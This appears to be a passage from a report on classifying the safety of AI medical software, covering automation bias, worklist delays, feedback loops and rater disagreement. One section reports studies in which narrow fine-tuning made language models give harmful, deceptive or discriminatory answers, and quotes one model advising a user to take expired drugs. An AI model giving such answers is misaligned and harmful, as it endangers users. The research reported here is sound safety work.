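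A smaller experiment comes closer to the X-ray list. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, an invented AI labelled each image "normal" or "abnormal", and it labelled four of the cancers "normal". Without AI, the radiologists missed the cancer in 2.7% of their readings of those four images. With the wrong label, they missed it in between 20.7% and 33.0% of readings, depending on how the researchers presented the label.

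How the AI's answer was presented made some difference. The radiologists missed 33.0% when the AI gave only a label, and 20.7% when it also drew a box around suspicious areas on the images it called abnormal. The four cancers the AI missed had no box, but the researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could spend on images without one. The radiologists also agreed with more of the AI's false alarms when they believed that the hospital would keep the AI's answer on file, perhaps because a recorded disagreement might count against them later.

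Only five radiologists remained in the analysis, because a sixth saw through the cover story. Each read four images, so there were only 20 readings per session. The 95% confidence interval for the highest figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

In two other studies, readers using a machine aid found fewer of the cancers it had missed than readers without it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. They found a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read unaided, and 39% when they used the AI. In an older mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, readers without a computer aid found 46% of the cancers that the aid had missed, while a separate group using the aid found 21%.

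The next table converts these results into miss rates and applies them to a model that misses 5% of urgent findings. The last two columns are illustrative because none of the studies tested the X-ray list.

| Study | Reader misses, unaided | Reader misses, with AI | Passes both at the unaided rate | Passes both at the rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, label only | 2.7% | 33% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
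| Mammograms, eye-tracking | 29% | 61% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Mammograms, older computer aid | 54% | 79% | 2.7% | 4.0% |

The assumed 40% is therefore not extreme. The table also shows both reasons for a high miss rate. In the eye-tracking study, unaided readers missed 29% of these cancers, which suggests that the images were difficult, and the AI's failure to flag them added another 32 percentage points.

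In one study, false alarms from an AI misled less experienced readers but not the most experienced. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked harmless vessels as aneurysms, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each figure is based on only 30 readings. A false alarm is also easier to resist than a miss, because the mark shows the reader where to look, whereas a reader who doubts a "normal" label has to search the whole image.

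A sorted list may influence radiologists even if they never see a score. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that AI triage changes how common disease is among the images a radiologist reads, which may unconsciously shift the threshold for calling something abnormal. Suppose the invented hospital takes 200 X-rays a day, of which 20 are urgent. The model moves 19 of the urgent ones and 31 others to the top. The urgent patient it missed most needs the radiologist's attention, but that X-ray is now the only urgent one among the remaining 150, whereas one in ten was urgent before sorting.

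### Doctors who consulted a language model

Later trials tested fluent written advice instead of a label on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

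The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups had sound advice in three of the six cases, so if the whole loss fell on the other three, it was about 28 points per case. The flawed advice also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

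Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician. A manufacturer could not use this trial to argue that training makes a doctor a dependable check. Sánchez notes that every participant had the training, so the trial also cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Its main results do not separate junior from senior physicians, so the radiology studies are the better guide to the effect of experience.

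Wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from a machine or another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally when it was attributed to an AI system and when it was attributed to a human expert. If a hospital adds a senior colleague's opinion before the final decision, a wrong opinion may therefore mislead the physician in a similar way.

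Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics. To look for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish notes by doctors who had its help from notes by those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is a useful contrast to laboratory studies, in which nothing is at stake. But the researchers did not plant errors, and notes can look alike overall even if a few doctors followed bad advice.

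*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation from September 2026, tested spoken consultations in which an AI made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information. It found some evidence of over-reliance on the AI. An early suggestion may be harder to check than a late one, because it can also affect which questions the physician asks.

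### Skills that fade with use

A safeguard also has to work when the software is unavailable or the user has stopped trusting it. The main evidence on whether doctors keep their skill once they work with AI comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

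The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a relative fall of about 21%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. However, the study was not randomised, so a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI could explain some of the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly.

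If the duty radiologist lost skill at the same rate, the share of urgent findings they catch without help would fall from 90% to about 71%. Even with no automation bias, 0.05 × 0.29 ≈ 1.5% of urgent findings would then get past both the model and the radiologist. A usability test before launch cannot detect this loss of skill, because its participants learned to read X-rays without the product.

### When people and AI do better together

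AI can also improve doctors' performance. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. They found 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8%, raised no more false alarms and had 44% less reading to do. In a randomised colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. Sánchez rates this evidence of benefit as stronger than the evidence of harm, although it concerns detection, not deaths.

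A defender of human review could cite these trials to justify a lower class. But a good average is compatible with a weak check. Suppose the duty radiologist alone misses 10% of urgent findings and the model alone misses 5%. Working together, the radiologist overlooks only 2% of the findings that the model marks as urgent, but 40% of those it calls normal:

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 3.9%

Together, the radiologist and the model miss 3.9% of findings, fewer than either misses alone. But when the model fails, the radiologist misses 40%, four times the 10% a manufacturer might have assumed. The 40% rate is the relevant one for the decision tree, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the product would use the 3.9% rate.

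Studies of disagreements between readers and AI provide better evidence that human review works as a safeguard. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* counted 86 cases in which at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them, including 52 in which the AI had missed a fracture. This shows that readers can overrule an AI that flags nothing when the fracture is visible enough to them. But the count leaves out cases in which most readers accepted the AI's mistake, and a majority of radiologists is a stronger safeguard than the single reader most hospitals can afford.

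Whether the person is better at the task than the model also seems to matter. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration between people and AI improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Medical Economics reports on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

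This is partly because people also reject good advice. Both epocrates and Medical Economics report that about three quarters of studies on algorithmic advice found that people distrust it, experts most of all. Experience may therefore make a reader more likely to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones.

These findings suggest that human review should count most toward lowering a class where people are clearly better than the model at spotting its mistakes. That was easier to assume when models were weaker. A manufacturer who advertises a model as more accurate than radiologists, but relies on a radiologist to catch its errors, needs separate evidence that the radiologist can catch them. This may still be possible, since a less accurate reader can catch mistakes that the model misses.

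### Limits that work whatever the model does

A hardware limit avoids most of these difficulties. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle* describes independent hardware mechanisms that prevent harm even when the software fails. If a drug pump's motor cannot deliver more than ten millilitres an hour and a learned component commands fifty, the patient gets ten, whether the command came from a rare input, a bad training set or a bug. The second factor in the formula for two misses is then the hardware's failure rate, which does not change when the model becomes more persuasive or the nurse more tired.

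| | Hardware limit | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Does its success depend on which mistake the model makes? | No, within the range the limit covers | Yes, because some mistakes look plausible |
| Does a better model weaken it? | No | It can, if users trust the model more |
| What must the manufacturer measure? | The limit and how often the hardware fails | How often users catch the model's own mistakes |

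The pump's limit protects only against giving too much. It does not help a patient who needs five millilitres and receives none, and ten millilitres may be safe for an adult but too much for a baby. Hardware limits work best where the danger is too much force, speed, heat or dose.

The only such quantity to cap in the X-ray list is the waiting time, and the nearest equivalent to a cap is the separate timer that brings forward any image left unread for an hour. The timer does not use the model's score, so a wrong score cannot affect it. But if 40 images are waiting and each takes six minutes, the radiologist reads ten in the first hour, and the timer then brings forward the other 30 together, which makes the patient with the collapsed lung no easier to find among them. The timer limits the delay only if the hospital has enough radiologists to keep the queue to about an hour.

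Manufacturers can make a human check more like a hardware limit by hiding the model's answer until the reader has recorded an opinion. The score then can't influence the reader, although difficult images are still hard to read. If the readers in the eye-tracking study had worked this way, their miss rate on cancers the AI missed should have stayed near 29% instead of rising to 61%. However, someone has to examine every image without help, which gives up some of the time that hospitals buy AI to save.

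Explanations are a less certain remedy for automation bias. Sánchez notes that software usually computes them after the prediction and that they do not reproduce how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer could make the bias worse.

Whatever the design, the manufacturer has to test readers on the model's own misses, mixed in with its correct answers. Such a test needs many images. If readers overlook two of 20 misses, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in ten, readers would have to catch all 29 of 29 misses, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A model that misses 5% of urgent findings produces 29 misses in about 580 urgent images. Readers whose true rate is 5% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time, so a manufacturer who expects readers to overlook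 some misses needs a larger test.

### Human oversight as a duty under the AI Act

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category if its use is on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classed as high-risk.

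This position concerns the AI Act's list of uses. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer can still count a user's check when setting a software safety class.

The person's role can matter indirectly under the Act. A provider may claim an exemption if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work a person has already finished, and the way people use the system can help prove this. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and the Commission says that adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough by itself to claim the exemption. Freshfields notes that a system that ranks or scores material for a person to assess goes beyond a procedural task.

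Software that ranks emergency calls for a dispatcher is high-risk under the draft guidelines, even if the dispatcher listens carefully to every call. The corresponding duties will apply from 2 December 2027. If the software is also a medical device, the manufacturer could lower it from class C to class A under IEC 62304 by showing that the dispatcher catches enough of its mistakes. The AI Act would then require the provider to design for human oversight, and the manufacturer could use that same oversight to justify doing less work on the software under IEC 62304.

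## Harm without a failed component, and classes that go out of date

Failure consequence analysis begins with a part that fails, but patients can also be harmed when no part fails. Emergent harm arises from interactions between parts that each meet their own specification. These parts include people and the rules they work by. A functional insufficiency, by contrast, is a limit in the design of a single function.

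Interactions of this kind also bear on the fifth premise of the method, that a class stays right once a manufacturer has set it.

### An accurate list and a longer wait

Suppose the X-ray model's specification requires it to find 95% of urgent images. The radiology department's rules require staff to report images at the top of the list within an hour and all others within 24 hours. Before the hospital bought the software, radiologists read images in order of arrival, and an urgent one waited about two hours. The model now moves 19 of the day's 20 urgent images and 31 of the 180 others to the top.

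For the first few months, the radiologists also read the other 150 images the same day. They find only one urgent image among them, so they gradually start leaving the bottom of the list until the next morning. With invented waiting times, the effect looks like this:

| Wait for an urgent image | Before the software | First months | After staff change their habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 that the model finds | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
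| The one that it misses | 2 hours | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| Average of all 20 | 2 hours | about 40 minutes | about 70 minutes |

A patient whose image the model misses now waits seven times as long as before, but a manager who tracks only the average wait will see an improvement, because the average stays well below the original two hours. Every part still meets its specification. The model finds 95% of urgent images, the viewer shows the list in the right order, and the radiologists report everything within 24 hours.

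The low score is a mistake on that image, but the specification allows one in twenty. The same mistake delayed the patient by two hours at first and twelve later, although the model had not changed. The severity s(x, y) in the formula for worst harm depends here on what the staff do, and the model's accuracy has changed that, so an analyst who treats severity as fixed will use the wrong value.

Sorting a worklist can lengthen the longest wait even if staff keep reading to the bottom of the list. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays, based on the pace at which a Hamburg hospital takes and reports them. When X-rays were read in order of arrival, those showing a collapsed lung waited 80 minutes on average and 890 at most. When an AI sorted the list but missed 18% of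 collapsed lungs, the average fell to 36 minutes and the maximum rose to 1,178. Reducing the misses to 5% led to more false alarms, and the maximum was 1,293 minutes.

A rule that moved any image to the front after a set time cut the maximum from 1,178 to 979 minutes and raised the average to only 39 minutes. Each maximum comes from a single image, so small differences between them mean little. The simulated radiologist worked through the whole list every day, and the longest waits would be longer if real staff stopped early.

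The benefit of a sorted list also depends on the rest of the hospital. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a randomised trial with 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. The AI moved suspicious images forward on some days but not others, and the median time to a CT scan was 53 days either way. Lung cancer is less urgent than a collapsed lung, but the trial suggests that a sorting model should not be judged only by how well it sorts images.

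### Starting from the patient

An analyst who examines each part separately will probably overlook the longer wait. As with the ranking and checking models, the software and the radiologists each look harmless if the other behaves as expected. The convention of assuming that software always fails makes the problem harder to see, because staff stop reading the bottom of the list only when the model is nearly always right.

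Defenders of the method can reply that a good analyst starts from the hazard and works back to its causes. If the hazard is an unread scan showing a collapsed lung, the analyst would list everything that could delay the reading, including a low score, a short-staffed evening and a habit of leaving the lowest-ranked scans until morning. System-theoretic hazard analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, works in roughly this way.

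The reply is fair, and the analyst who put the X-ray list in class C did start from the patient. But the first question in the IEC 62304 decision tree is whether a software failure can lead to a hazardous situation, so the tree does not prompt anyone to look for harm without a failure. The manufacturer also sets the class before any hospital uses the product, but reading habits change months after installation and differ between hospitals. The analyst can foresee that staff might stop reading the bottom of the list, but someone has to observe them to find out whether they have.

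### When a model changes its own data

A feedback loop arises when a model's outputs change the data that the model later receives or that developers use to retrain it. Scotland's health service has a well-documented example in SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care.

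Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) built version 4 of the score from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*). Throughout those years, doctors could see version 3 and act on it. If they prevented admissions among the patients it rated as high-risk, the records would make those patients look safer than they were.

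Suppose that, without extra care, 40 of every 100 patients with a certain combination of illnesses would need an emergency admission. Version 3 predicts a risk of 40% for them, so their doctors give them extra care, and only 20 need admission. Version 4, trained on the resulting records, predicts a risk of 20%. If version 4 replaces version 3 and doctors give extra care only to patients with scores above 30%, these patients lose that care and the number of admissions returns to 40.

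Version 4 has no fault in this example, since it learned correctly from its data. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the test records come from the same years as the training data. Version 4 did better than version 3 in such tests. Of the 50,000 people each version rated at highest risk, about 4,000 more in version 4's group later had an emergency admission or died.

Liley and colleagues proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which would be 40% for the patients in the example. This makes the predictions slightly less accurate overall and requires Public Health Scotland to keep calculating the old score, but it guards against underestimating risk. The researchers present the underestimation as a potential hazard, not as harm that has already happened.

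A feedback loop can also confirm a model's mistakes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. Better machines might meanwhile have made it possible to save them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

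Something similar could happen with the X-ray list. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model each year and counts an image as urgent if the radiologist telephoned the ward about it. If the ward has already treated the patient by the time a radiologist finds a missed collapsed lung the next morning, nobody telephones. The image enters the training data as routine, and the next version is more likely to give such images a low score. More frequent retraining may not help. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer* points out that repeated retraining does not by itself guarantee a stable or desirable result when predictions influence outcomes.

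Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials comparing hospitals or wards that use the model with others that do not, to measure the effect of using it. Such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date before they end.

### Training on one task that changes others

A small update to handwritten software can often be confined to one part of the program. If a developer changes how the program prints invoices, the developer can use segregation to show that the change does not affect the part that calculates doses. A language model has no such internal boundaries, because training it for one task changes weights that also affect its other answers.

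*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the effects can spread. In experiments first released in February 2025, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on the flaw.

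The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to rate the answers for harm. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. One fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user look in the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them feel woozy.

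Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It happens inside a single model, whereas emergent harm arises between parts. Insecure code alone did not produce it. When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the fine-tuned model did not show similar misalignment on other questions. Training on secure code did not produce it either. The researchers suspect that the model learns an apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

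Other teams have found the effect with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

The largest comparison is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items, and left out any item on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

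shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has a shift of 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the differences. For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and the shift was close to zero. They trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

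A manufacturer could easily miss such a change with a short test. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues found many pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical results on the short test but behaved clearly differently on the long one.

Repairs may also be less thorough than they look. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, and further training on bad advice then had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team made the lengths similar, training on bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but concluded that it depends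 heavily on superficial features of the data.

These experiments do not show that every small update is dangerous. The researchers deliberately used bad examples, and good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before the problem appeared. The experiments also used language models, not models that score X-rays.

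They do undermine the assumption that an update affects only the task it is meant to improve. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a hospital's message assistant on 6,000 answers about bills, and most of them turn out to be wrong. The developer would then have good reason to check what the assistant tells patients with chest pain. For heart imaging, *PRIME 2.0* recommends repeating all the tests from before the original release whenever developers refine a model. That is expensive, but nobody has to guess which abilities the update has changed.

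### How a correct class becomes wrong

A model's performance can also decline without an update. *PRIME 2.0* lists causes of this drift, such as a change in the patients, a new scanner or a revised definition of a disease. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields deteriorated over time. It warns that this figure does not predict how many medical tools will deteriorate. Liley and colleagues found no significant decline when they trained a version of the Scottish score on data up to May 2014 and tested it until 2017.

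Drift alone does not change a software safety class, because the analyst has already assumed that the software fails. If the X-ray model's miss rate rises from 5% to 15%, three times as many patients wait too long, but the software stays in the same class. The class becomes wrong when drift or another change invalidates another assumption behind it. A manufacturer may have justified class A by showing that emergency doctors phone about suspicious cases and that the radiologists read every image the same day. If the hospital closes its emergency department, or the radiologists go home early, the justification no longer holds.

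An update can also give an existing output a new meaning. Suppose users ask for a clearer display, so the manufacturer adds the word "normal" beside every low score. The model and its scores don't change, but a low score that meant "read this later" now looks like a diagnosis, and a junior doctor might send a patient home because of it.

Hospitals can make such a change themselves. If staff use the scores at night to decide which patients may go home before a radiologist has seen their X-rays, the list becomes a discharge tool even though its code hasn't changed. Manufacturers may encourage wider use too. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market were advertised as having abilities beyond their authorised uses.

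General-purpose models are especially easy to repurpose. A company can use a language model to draft marketing emails one day and answer questions about medication the next. Someone who classified the model for marketing emails would learn almost nothing about its risks to patients.

### Small changes to a stroke chatbot

*Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examined how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke. Specialists in human-computer interaction identified ten design questions and judged how EU law would treat different answers. Four legal scholars reviewed these judgements over three rounds, until the group agreed.

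Three of the design choices are the chatbot's role, its actionability and its proactivity. Its role can range from an assistant that looks up appointments to a clinical expert. Actionability is how directly a reply tells the patient what to do, and proactivity is whether the chatbot offers advice without being asked. The table gives some of the team's examples and the effect the team thinks each would likely have under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

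| Original design | Small change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a daily walk to the general public | Recommends the same walk to stroke survivors to help them regain movement | May become a medical device |
| Reads out from a patient's record that a blood-thinning drug is due at noon | Corrects a patient who thinks the drug is due in the morning | May become a medical device, and then at least class IIa |
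| Shows everyone the same tip of the day | Predicts that a patient's prescription is running out and suggests a refill | Becomes much more likely to count as a medical device |
| Collects questionnaire answers for a health registry | Alerts a clinician if an answer mentions self-harm | Probably moves from outside the regulation to class IIb |

In the first row, only the audience and the stated purpose change, and the advice stays the same. In the second row, both designs use the same record, but the changed one tells the patient whether their plan is right. Proactive advice can strengthen the impression that a chatbot is meant to guide treatment, but it does not by itself make the chatbot a medical device.

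The last row is awkward because the change is a safeguard. If the chatbot asks about self-harm and ignores the answers, the manufacturer may be liable under national law. If it alerts a clinician, the manufacturer probably needs a notified body. A standard message with a helpline number generally avoids both problems, so a manufacturer may choose it even where an alert would protect patients better.

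Marsfeldt and colleagues stress that regulators may interpret the law differently, and no authority has ruled on these examples. The examples concern the device's regulatory class, which is separate from its software safety class. But several of the changes would affect the software safety class too, because they alter the harm a wrong answer can cause. A poor tip of the day is harmless to most people, but a wrong correction about a blood-thinning drug could cause a bleed or another stroke.

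If the chatbot runs on a language model, a developer could make some of these changes by editing a few lines of its written instructions, while retraining the whole model might leave its purpose and legal status unchanged. The amount of technical work in an update is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should reconsider the class.

General-purpose chatbots usually fall outside the Medical Device Regulation, according to Marsfeldt and colleagues, because their makers do not intend them for medical purposes and warn users not to rely on them for health advice. Patients consult them anyway. A patient may ask a regulated product or an unregulated one the same question about wine and stroke medication, and a wrong answer from either could do the same harm.

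### Planning changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration offers a partial answer for products that developers expect to update. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve future changes together with the original device. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
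- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how the manufacturer will manage data and retrain the model
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps this approach.

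*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update under such a plan. The product, Fibresolve, helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The plan also called for comparing the update with the previous version in subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any of them. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set.

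A comparison by subgroup would help with the X-ray list. The manufacturer could plan to retrain the model every year with more images from portable scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it performed at least as well as the old one on both kinds of scanner. An update that improved average performance but missed more patients scanned at the bedside would then fail the test.

Almarie and colleagues found such plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine learning devices (16.7%) that the agency authorised in 2024. The guidance was new then, so later figures may be higher.

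The plans cover only a manufacturer's deliberate changes to a device, not changes in how people use it, such as radiologists who stop reading the bottom of a list or a hospital that starts using urgency scores to send patients home. The plans also do not correct mistakes in the original classification. If the manufacturer wrongly assumed that staff would read every image the same day, each approved update relies on the same assumption.

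To notice such changes, the manufacturer has to monitor how people use the product. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting data drift after a product goes on sale. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds in advance, one that triggers an investigation and another that stops the software. For the X-ray list, a threshold based on the model's accuracy or the average wait would miss the change in the radiologists' habits. The manufacturer would need to track the longest wait for an urgent image, or the number of images still unread at the end of the day.

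## Whether analysts reach the same class, and the right one

The fifth premise of failure consequence analysis also requires reliability, meaning that competent analysts reach the same class. Validity means that the class is right. Three analysts who all put the X-ray list in class A would be reliable, but they would be wrong if the hospital has no adequate safeguard and a badly sorted list can kill a patient.

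Each component has only one right class, so the share of analysts who are right cannot exceed the share who chose the most common class. If three analysts choose classes A, B and C, at most one of them is right. Analysts who agree may still be wrong, because they may all make the same mistake.

Validity is also harder to test. A death can prove that a class was too low, but a component whose class is too low may run for years without an accident. Researchers therefore need a substitute for the right answer, such as a hospital's incident reports or the examples given in a law.

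### Twelve specialists and a driverless pod

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, tested how consistently specialists assign an ASIL, the carmakers' rating based on severity, exposure and controllability. Eight of the twelve participants, who came from North America and Europe, had joined international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The researchers split the participants into three groups of four and described a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. Each group had to agree on ratings for the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and for the pod braking when it should not.

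The groups rated both events in four 25-minute rounds. Khastgir and colleagues moved people between groups after rounds one and three, but each group kept its moderator. Before round three, they handed out written rules for rating severity and controllability.

| Round | Written rules | ASILs for driving into someone | ASILs for unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
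| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| 4 | Yes | Still up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

For each event in round one, at most one of the three groups can have been right. The widest gap came in round two, when two groups rated the collision ASIL C, the second most demanding level, and the third rated it QM, which requires no special safety process.

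In that round all three groups gave the collision the highest severity rating, S3, so they must have disagreed about exposure or controllability. With severity at 3, these two ratings have to add up to 6 for ASIL C and to 3 or less for QM, provided each is at least 1. The groups that chose ASIL C must therefore have assumed that the dangerous situation arises at least once a month (E3), while the group that chose QM must have assumed that it arises no more than a few times a year (E2).

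The researchers wrote no rules for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, the rating for situations that arise on almost every trip. For the collision, exposure varied more than any other rating.

### Why written rules did not settle the ratings

The severity rules listed the type of obstacle and the speeds involved. If the pod hit a pedestrian while travelling faster than 16 kilometres an hour, the rating was S2 if the pedestrian was almost standing still and S3 if the pedestrian was walking at a normal pace. Khastgir and colleagues asked the participants not to question the rules, but left the interpretation to them.

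The groups in round three had the same members as in round two, but they gave three different ASILs for each event even when using the rules. Their controllability ratings were further apart than before. To save time, the researchers had shortened the rules and left out details such as whether the collision was head-on or from the side. Each group filled these gaps with different assumptions. One group attributed the variation to people's experience and training, and another to cultural differences in how experts understand severity and exposure.

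In round four all three groups rated the unintended braking ASIL A, but two of them put its severity at S1 (light and moderate injuries) and one at S2 (severe injuries). Different ratings can add up to the same ASIL. For example, S1, E4 and C2 add up to 7, which is ASIL A, and so do S2, E4 and C1. IEC 62304 separates class B from class C by the seriousness of the injury, so under that standard the same disagreement about severity could have led to two different classes.

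The workshop had only three groups and two events, so it can show that experienced people sometimes disagree widely, but not how often. It is also weak evidence that the rules improve agreement. By round four, everyone had discussed the same events three times, which could have brought the groups closer together even without rules, and Khastgir and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without the rules throughout.

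Rules can also lead groups to agree on a wrong answer. Several rows of the controllability rules rate a pod moving at less than 11 kilometres an hour as harder to control than one moving at 11 to 16, when all other conditions are the same. Groups that followed these rows would agree even if the rows were mistaken. The researchers left checking whether the rules are valid to later workshops.

### What two hospital teams left out

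Hospitals use a related method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team maps a process, lists the ways each step can fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

In 2009 the pharmacy researchers Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber published a comparison of two teams who had analysed the same process at two teaching hospitals in England. The process was the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing and monitoring. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, sets out the results:

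| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes listed | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams also disagreed completely about which five failures mattered most. A hospital would have spent its money differently depending on which team's list it followed.

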